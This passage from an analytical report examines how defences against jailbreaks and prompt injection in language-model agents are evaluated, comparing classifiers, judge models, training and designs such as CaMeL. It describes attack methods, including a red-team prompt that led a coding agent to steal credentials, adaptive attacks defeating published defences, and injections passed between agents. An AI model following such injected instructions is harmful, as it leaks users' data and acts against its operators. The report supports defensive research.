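Other results in the same paper are less impressive and probably more realistic. The system caught 98.7% of role-play and novel jailbreaks, so it missed them at about 300 times the rate implied by the headline figure. In tests across five languages, it caught 94.3% to 99.5% of attacks. During live testing, adding 500 new attack prompts raised recall by 4.2%, so recall cannot have been much above 96% before. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 0.007% on one outside test set of 100 harmful prompts. A single miss would have been 1%, so this figure cannot simply be the share of prompts missed.

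Hasan and colleagues later added the missed prompt and the false alarms to the system's index. This may help with similar prompts, but a better score on the same test would no longer be evidence of improvement.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much testing a classifier on prompts from its training datasets can inflate results. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. This means that, among pairs of one harmless prompt and one attack, the harmless prompt scored higher in 88 of every 1,000, up from 4. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

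Much of the difference probably comes from probes learning to recognise the datasets. Several datasets contain only attacks and several contain only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises a prompt's source can infer its label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Dataset recognition explains only part of the difference, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. The pooled AUROC may slightly exaggerate the drop, since it combines scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points.

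Keeping the training and test prompts apart does not solve the problem if both are of the same kind. Kramár and colleagues used no prompt in both sets, yet their attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Prompt Guard 2 likewise did far worse in the SafeReview test than on Meta's own benchmark.

### Repeated attempts

A block rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

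1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An attacker facing a classifier that blocks 95% of attacks has a better than even chance of getting one through in 14 attempts. If the classifier blocks 99.9%, the chance of success within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and it takes 693 attempts to reach an even chance.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic cites these rates for its model-level defences in general, which include training as well as classifiers, so they don't measure how often any one classifier misses an attack.

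The 5–6% is lower than the formula's 9.5%, but rounding could explain the whole difference. A rate of "roughly 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9%.

In other tests of Claude models, the gaps between the formula and the published results are too large for rounding to explain. The table compares the formula with results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The tests differed, so the rows cannot be used to rank the models.

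| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 100.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row, most likely because some targets are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that every attempt succeeds against 5% of targets and no attempt succeeds against the other 95%. The success rate is 5% on the first attempt and still 5% after 100, but the formula gives 99.4%. Smaller differences between targets also make the estimate too high, though by less, because the attacker's extra attempts go mostly to the difficult targets.

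Attacks also vary in how often they succeed, so an average success rate of 0.1% can include a few that work almost every time. An attacker who finds one of these does not need 100 attempts. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that told it to steal credentials. When the researcher repeated the prompt 25 times, it worked 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect.

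An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. The reported figures combine the two effects, so a result below the formula's estimate does not mean that adapting the attack was useless. The estimate could be far too low for a defence tested only against fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

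The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on what happens after a failure. A company that bans accounts after repeated flags can limit how often a jailbreaker tries. It has less control over someone who plants injections in web pages, because that person does not need an account and can use as many pages as they like.

### What counts as one attack

Suppose a red-teamer sends 500 prompts in 50 conversations over ten hours, and one prompt gets a harmful answer. The defence failed on 0.2% of prompts, in 2% of conversations and against 100% of attackers, and the red-teamer found one jailbreak in ten hours. All four figures are correct, but the per-prompt figure makes the defence look much stronger than the per-attacker figure does.

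Anthropic's test of browser agents gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but the published rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, it was 1.4%. The samples in the test ranged from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so between about 31 and 45 succeeded. If the attacker used all 100 attempts each time, there were only 22 to 32 environments. The successes could all have come from one environment, or every environment could have had at least one. The 1.4% rate is therefore compatible with the attacker breaking into anywhere from about 3% to 100% of the environments.

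Counting whole conversations rather than single messages can make a classifier look better. If a conversation contains ten harmful messages and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it flags 99.9% of these conversations. That may be good enough for finding accounts to ban, but it is much less useful for blocking answers, because the user may have received several before the first flag. OpenAI's 98.7% was also a rate per conversation, which is one reason not to compare it with the rates for single prompts in other studies.

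Rates per query, such as those from Anthropic's bounty programmes, depend on whose queries the developer counts. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, to leave out people who might not have been red-teaming. Counting everyone's queries would have produced fewer vulnerabilities per query with the same classifiers.

### Misses that do no harm

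A block rate can also make a defence look worse than it is, because an attack that gets past the classifier may not get a harmful answer. If *b* is the block rate and *h* is the share of missed attacks that obtain the harmful result, the attack success rate is

(1 − *b*) × *h*.

In Rao and colleagues' pipeline without its linear classifier, *h* was 2.1%. If a classifier stopped 95% of attacks and *h* stayed the same, the attack success rate would be about 0.1%.

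A developer cannot safely assume that *h* measured on one set of attacks holds for another. People who can fool the classifier may also be better at fooling the model, which would raise *h*, or they may have disguised their question so heavily that the model misunderstands it, which would lower *h*. The only way to find out is to examine the model's answers to attacks that got past the classifier.

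A block rate also depends on how answers are judged harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that many automatic graders greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judges. It also found that test questions were often vague, unanswerable or not forbidden. If a classifier lets such a question through, that counts as a miss, even though there was little reason to block it.

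Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off at half of an unguarded model's score, which excludes empty answers but is arbitrary. An answer at 49% of that score counts as a failed attack even if it contains the one detail the attacker needed, and someone could combine several partial answers into a better one.

The degree to which an attack succeeds matters less for prompt injections. If an injection makes an agent send a password to a stranger, the harm is done even if the agent does everything else badly.

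### High scores from useless defences

Even a classifier that flags every prompt can have a fairly high F1. If half the test prompts are attacks, it has a block rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. That is higher than the F1 of some real detectors that miss many attacks but rarely block harmless prompts.

The same thing can happen less obviously when developers train an agent to resist injections. In 2026 an independent researcher trained several open models in this way and counted an attack as resisted if the model did not make the tool call that the attacker wanted. Mistral Nemo's resistance rose by 82 percentage points. But on 89 prompts without an injection, it called a tool only once, compared with 65 times before training. It had become almost useless as an agent, but it scored as more secure because it rarely called any tool.

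A Llama model's resistance score in the same experiment rose from 22% to 84%, and the improvement seems real. The model still acted on all the clean prompts, and in 73 of the 90 cases where it resisted an injection, it then used the right tool for the user's task. The experiment was small and informal, but it shows why the resistance score was not enough to tell the two models apart. Chennabasappa and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of Prompt Guard 2 by also reporting how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

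### What a report should contain

Small tests need an interval even when no attack succeeds. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the success rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The 95% confidence interval extends to 2.8%, so the true attack success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about one in 36.

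Some evaluations already deal with several of these problems together. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one, Gate AI, that fixes a single threshold at a low false positive rate, removes duplicates across datasets and tests each detector on datasets left out of its training. For a block rate to be usable, a report should give:

- the false positive rate at the same threshold, both for ordinary traffic and for harmless prompts that resemble attacks;
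- the data on which the developer set the threshold;
- the sources of the training and test prompts, with results for at least one source that the developer left out of training;
- the number of attacks in the test and an interval for the block rate;
- the unit counted, the number of attempts allowed and the success rate after the last attempt as well as the first;
- whether the attackers could revise their attacks in response to the defence;
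- the definition of a successful attack and, for agents, the share of ordinary tasks they still complete with the defence switched on.

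## How small classifiers compare with other guardrails

A developer can also defend a model with keyword rules, a large guard model, a general language model instructed to act as a judge, extra training of the model, or a design that limits what an injected instruction can do. Block rates depend on the test, so the fairest comparisons come from the few studies that ran several defences on the same data. Most of these studies tested prompt injections against agents.

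### Keyword rules and large guard models

A keyword or pattern rule searches text for fixed phrases or formats, such as a known jailbreak or anything formatted like a card number. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, gives rules of thumb for the delay of under 5 milliseconds for a pattern rule, 15 to 50 for a trained classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as a judge. People have to keep adding rules, because a rule misses any attack with a different wording. Rules also flag harmless requests, such as a programmer asking whether to ignore a compiler warning. In the web-request cascade tested by Kisielewicz and colleagues, hand-written rules held back many recent attacks that Jev would have escalated.

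Anyone who adds any separate guardrail must decide what happens when it stops working. Splunk advises blocking traffic if the check is critical to safety and letting it through if the check only adjusts something minor, such as tone.

Some large guard models, including IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept the policy as ordinary text at run time, so an operator can change the rules by editing a paragraph. Changing the rules for a small classifier would require new labels and retraining. However, using a large guard model means running billions of parameters on every message.

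If the policy is fixed, a larger model may help little, since the student models of da Cruz Filho and colleagues performed almost as well as their much larger teacher. For detecting injections, training on the right task matters more than size. In Shire and Kim's test, ProtectAI's classifier outperformed the larger Llama Guard.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares specialist guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models on the same 7,232 prompts. Some caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, so Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model based on which error would harm the product more. NVIDIA, which made several of the guard models, was a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

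### General models as judges

A general language model can act as a guardrail without further training if it is told what to look for. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks with planted instructions that Meta used to test Prompt Guard 2. PromptArmor prompts a model to check whether a tool result contains an injection. If the model finds one, it copies out the injected passage, and the software deletes that passage so the agent can continue.

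The table compares PromptArmor with other defences for an agent running on GPT-4.1. In the third column of figures, an attack goal counts as achieved if any of four attack types achieved it, so each figure reflects up to four attempts per goal.

| Defence | Injections missed | Clean tool results flagged | Attack goals achieved | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
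| ProtectAI classifier | 22.0% | 28.4% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| DataSentinel | 48.8% | 0.1% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| Delimiters | – | – | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Repeated prompt | – | – | 29.9% | 76.4% |
| Tool filter | – | – | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| MELON | – | – | 3.2% | 58.6% |

The ProtectAI classifier, a small DeBERTa encoder, stopped about two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without the classifier. False alarms partly explain this drop. If errors are independent, an agent that reads five clean tool results has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm.

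*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar loss with GPT-4o as the agent. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 60.9% of tasks without a defence and 32.0% with an injection detector. Some AgentDojo injections make the task impossible by overwriting information it requires, but that flaw affects the undefended agent too, so it does not explain the drop.

The comparison favours PromptArmor because its judge can check a tool result against the user's task, whereas the ProtectAI classifier receives only the text. PromptArmor also has the advantage of deleting the injection and letting the task continue. Shi and colleagues report the classifier's results at a single setting, and a higher threshold would have reduced its false alarms but increased its misses.

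Delimiters and the repeated prompt are template defences, which change only how the software lays out the text. Delimiters mark where the untrusted data begins and ends, and they did little to stop attacks here. Repeating the user's request after the data adds only a few tokens, yet it nearly halved the number of successful attacks, and the agent completed more tasks than with no defence. The remaining attack success rate of 29.9% is still high.

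Models that detect injections from instructions alone have so far had to be large to work well. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with three sizes of the open model Qwen3. The version with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 62.6% of clean tool results. When it reasoned in writing first, it missed 75.7% of injections instead. The 8-billion version missed 26.6% of injections without reasoning and 15.8% with it, and the 32-billion version made almost no errors either way. Small models therefore need training on examples, not just instructions, to do this job.

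A model's instructions also affect how well it detects injections. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of injections until the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. It then missed 15.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11.2%.

PromptArmor also did well against an automated tool that searched for attacks on the defended agent, with only 0.34% of attack goals achieved. But those attacks were weak even against an undefended agent, where they achieved 37.0% of goals, compared with 70.5% for attacks that the same tool developed without PromptArmor in place. A more capable attacker might be able to avoid detection without weakening its attacks as much.

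### PromptSleuth's three levels of difficulty

Wang, Zhang and Gu tested eight defences against injections at three levels of difficulty in *PromptSleuth* (August 2025). The easy level reproduces earlier benchmarks. The medium level adds new kinds of attack, and the hard level mixes malicious instructions with several legitimate tasks in one prompt. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the share of attacks missed.

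| Defence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four template defences | 0% / – | 100% / 88–99% | 83–90% / 31–38% |
| Known-answer detection | – | 0% / 100% | – |
| DataSentinel | 0% / 0% | 40% / 55% | 100% / 28% |
| SecAlign | – | 50% / 60% | 60% / 70% |
| PromptArmor | 0.7% / 3.7% | – / 12% | 12% / 35% |

Known-answer detection gives a model a secret key to repeat, followed by the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. DataSentinel uses the same test with a model fine-tuned to be unusually easy to divert. SecAlign trains a model to follow legitimate instructions instead of injected ones.

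PromptArmor performed best, but it still missed about a third of the hard attacks. The other figures are less reliable. A defence that flags every harmless prompt and misses up to 99% of attacks labels almost every prompt the wrong way round, so the medium-level result for templates may come from a problem with the scoring. DataSentinel also missed 66.7% of attacks on the full benchmark but at most 55% at any level, which is impossible if the full benchmark simply combines the three levels.

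Wang and colleagues propose PromptSleuth, a defence that ignores how an injection is worded. A general model summarises the operator's prompt and the user's input as short task names, such as "manage email" and "send API token". It then labels each task in the input as related or unrelated to the operator's purpose, and the system flags the input if any task is unrelated.

With GPT-5-mini, PromptSleuth missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks on the full benchmark and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts. With the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini, it also missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks, but flagged 14.5% of harmless prompts. These results partly reflect the benchmark, which Wang and colleagues designed around PromptSleuth's own premise that an injection adds an unauthorised task. On AgentDojo, which other researchers built, the GPT-5-mini version did less well, missing 3.4% of injections and flagging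 2.4% of harmless cases.

An injected task that fits the application's purpose could get past this method. If an e-mail assistant's job includes sending messages, an injected instruction to forward one to a stranger may look related to that job. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which the model treated "write an email" and "send an email" as the same task.

On AgentDojo, PromptArmor missed 11.7% of injections in Wang and colleagues' test but only 0.1% to 0.5% in Shi and colleagues' tests with newer models. A likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, while Shi and colleagues used larger models. Each team found that its own method worked best, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

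Judges of this kind are slow. PromptSleuth took 1.78 seconds per prompt with GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues point out that the same models took 1.54 and 5.6 seconds respectively to answer a trivial question, so part of the delay occurs in any call to the model. But a system that waits for the verdict still incurs the full delay. At the prices Wang and colleagues list, processing a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each with GPT-4.1-mini costs $800, excluding the cost of generating the verdicts.

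The résumé test by Augey and colleagues showed the same trade-off, with GPT-5-mini catching more injections than a fine-tuned classifier but taking far longer.

### Decision models

Decision models are meant to offer a judge's flexibility at close to a classifier's cost. The operator writes a question in plain language, and the model gives a probability for each possible answer without writing any text, so running it costs about as much as having it read the input. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested one such model, Jev from the company TypeSafe, on web requests.

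*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril and two colleagues at Red Hat, October 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat sells software for running AI applications and has a commercial interest in the result, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal tested 40 models on a related task, classifying 1,985 synthetic emails, many of them harmless messages that resemble attacks. The largest language models scored highest overall, but each improvement cost far more than the one before. Jev and OpenAI's decision model scored well above the open decision models for their price. But when 99% of flags had to be correct, most models, including every open model that Abnormal ran itself, caught only a small fraction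 of the attacks. These results do not give a block rate for prompt attacks, because an injected instruction differs from a fraudulent invoice.

### Training the protected model

Safety training adds no separate check to each request, but it is only possible for someone who can change the model's weights. It can make a model worse at following ordinary instructions. Shi and colleagues left SecAlign and similar methods out of their comparison because agents trained this way performed poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks.

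Extra training can lower a model's attack success rate without reducing the share of user tasks it completes. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested such training on Llama 3.1 8B, using the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Fine-tuning on examples lowered the attack success rate from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 24.9% to 31.8%. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered attack success to zero and task completion to 28.2%. The original attack success rate was low partly because the model was too weak to complete most tasks, whether set by the user or an attacker.

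Safety training can fail badly against attackers who adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which simple adaptive jailbreaks succeeded almost every time against leading safety-trained models. Newer models resist standard injections much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested undefended agents on 949 injected tasks. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Even so, a classifier that prevents many attacks on an agent using GPT-4.1 may add much less protection to an agent using a newer model.

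### Designs that limit injected instructions

Some designs allow the model to read an injection but restrict what it can do next. A tool filter has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and removes the rest. In Shi and colleagues' test, this reduced successful attacks to 0.8%, but the agent completed only 18.8% of its tasks, probably because the filter removed tools it needed. The filter also cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires.

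MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the instruction for that call probably came from the data. MELON allowed 3.2% of attacks to succeed with a much smaller drop in completed tasks, but the second run roughly doubles the computation.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates trusted from untrusted text more strictly. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie:

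1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the operator's policies before every tool call.

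An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary and affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new step, such as sending the notes to someone else.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested it with teams of agents in which a lead agent delegates work to others. Based on their percentages, 610 of 4,745 attacks across five models succeeded without CaMeL (12.9%), and nine succeeded when every agent used it (0.2%). CaMeL therefore reduced successful attacks by about 98.5%.

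CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks that models completed. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One cause is that the planning model must write the whole program before it sees any data, so it cannot adjust when a tool returns something unexpected.

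All nine remaining attacks exploited the handoff between agents. The lead agent put untrusted text into its instructions for the next agent, whose planning model treated those instructions as trusted and wrote the attacker's step into its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any team where one agent reads untrusted data and agents can base instructions to each other on what they have read, some request will let the data change another agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own.

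Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps tool output out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against it in the same tests. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

CaMeL requires more work from an operator than a classifier does. The operator has to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle that output without seeing it. The operator also has to write the security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without these policies, so the results cover attempts to change which tools the agents call, but not attempts to corrupt the data passed through a legitimate call.

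The table brings the guardrails together. An empty cell means that no comparison on prompt attacks is available.

| Guardrail | How it works | Relative cost | Best like-for-like evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Search for fixed phrases or formats | Lowest | | New wording |
| Small classifier | Scores text after training on examples | Low | Caught 149 of 168 résumé injections in 29 ms each (Augey and colleagues) | Unfamiliar attacks and harmless lookalikes |
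| Large guard model | Judges text against a policy | High | Blocked 73.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 77.1% for a much smaller student (da Cruz Filho and colleagues) | Attacks outside its policy |
| General model as judge | Follows written instructions for spotting attacks | High | Caught 166 of the same 168 injections in 2,441 ms each (Augey and colleagues) | Injected tasks that fit the application |
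| Decision model | Gives a probability for each answer to a written question | Moderate | | Few attacks caught when false alarms must be very rare |
| Prompt template | Marks untrusted text or repeats the request | Almost none | Repeating the prompt cut attack success from 54.5% to 29.9% (Shi and colleagues) | Many standard attacks still succeed |
| Safety training | Changes the protected model's weights | Training, but no extra check per request | Cut attack success from 4.2% to 0.9% (*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*) | Adaptive attacks |
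| Tool filter | Removes tools before the agent reads data | One extra model call per task | Cut attack success from 54.5% to 0.8%, and tasks completed from 64.3% to 18.8% (Shi and colleagues) | Removes tools that the task needs |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted data | Extra model calls and lost tasks | Cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.2% (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Corrupted content, and handovers between agents |

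### The dispute over filters that sometimes fail

Critics argue that a filter that stops 95% of attacks fails as security because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that defences based on what a model has learned generally "do not provide hard security guarantees". Database programmers faced a similar problem with malicious text in queries, and they solved it reliably by keeping commands and data apart, as CaMeL does, rather than by getting better at recognising bad text.

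Defenders of filters reply that a filter makes attacks more expensive and does not have to work alone. The first part of this reply depends on what an attempt costs. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, costs the attacker *c* and is worth *V* when it succeeds, it is worth making as long as

*pV* > *c*.

A filter that stops 95% of attacks divides *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by 20. If every attempt would succeed without the filter and each success would gain the attacker $1,000, an attempt would be worth $50 on average with the filter. That may deter someone who loses a paid account with each failure, but not someone who can send another e-mail for almost nothing.

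Some evidence supports combining layers. Zhang (2025), in *A Real-Time, Self-Tuning Moderator Framework for Adversarial Prompt Detection*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash both as the protected model and as a judge of prompts and answers. On 65 automatically generated jailbreaks, the model alone gave harmful answers to 63.1%, and the judge alone let through 16.6%. Only 3.1% got past both, compared with about 10.5% if their errors had been independent. The difference probably arose because the judge could see the answers, so it would rightly pass a jailbreak that the model had already refused, which Zhang counts as a miss for the judge.

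The combination also refused 24.8% of 800 harmless or merely controversial prompts, compared with 12.3% for the model alone. Among the 550 plainly harmless prompts, refusals rose from 38 to 82.

The critics have the better argument when an agent can both read private data and send messages. One successful injection can leak a password, and banning the attacker afterwards does not undo the leak. The attacker can also keep planting and improving injections, and such adaptive attacks defeated the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Operators can instead use CaMeL or strictly limit the agent's tools, which prevents many harmful actions even if the model follows the injection.

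The defenders' argument is stronger for jailbreaks aimed at a long project, such as building a weapon, because the attacker needs many correct answers and each failed attempt can lead to a ban. CaMeL would not help against these jailbreaks because it treats the user's instructions as trusted, and the user is the attacker. The argument is weaker when a single answer, such as a working exploit for a software flaw, might do most of the harm. In that case, restricting the most capable models to vetted users protects more reliably than a filter.

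Filters are also hard to replace when the untrusted text is supposed to affect the result. A model that rates résumés or scientific papers has to read them, and an injection can raise the rating without calling a tool. CaMeL would keep the agent's plan intact but would not prevent the inflated score. A classifier can therefore be useful in front of a CaMeL agent, where it screens the text that the second model reads. If the classifier misses an injection, the second model's summary may be misleading, but the injection cannot add a step to the agent's plan.
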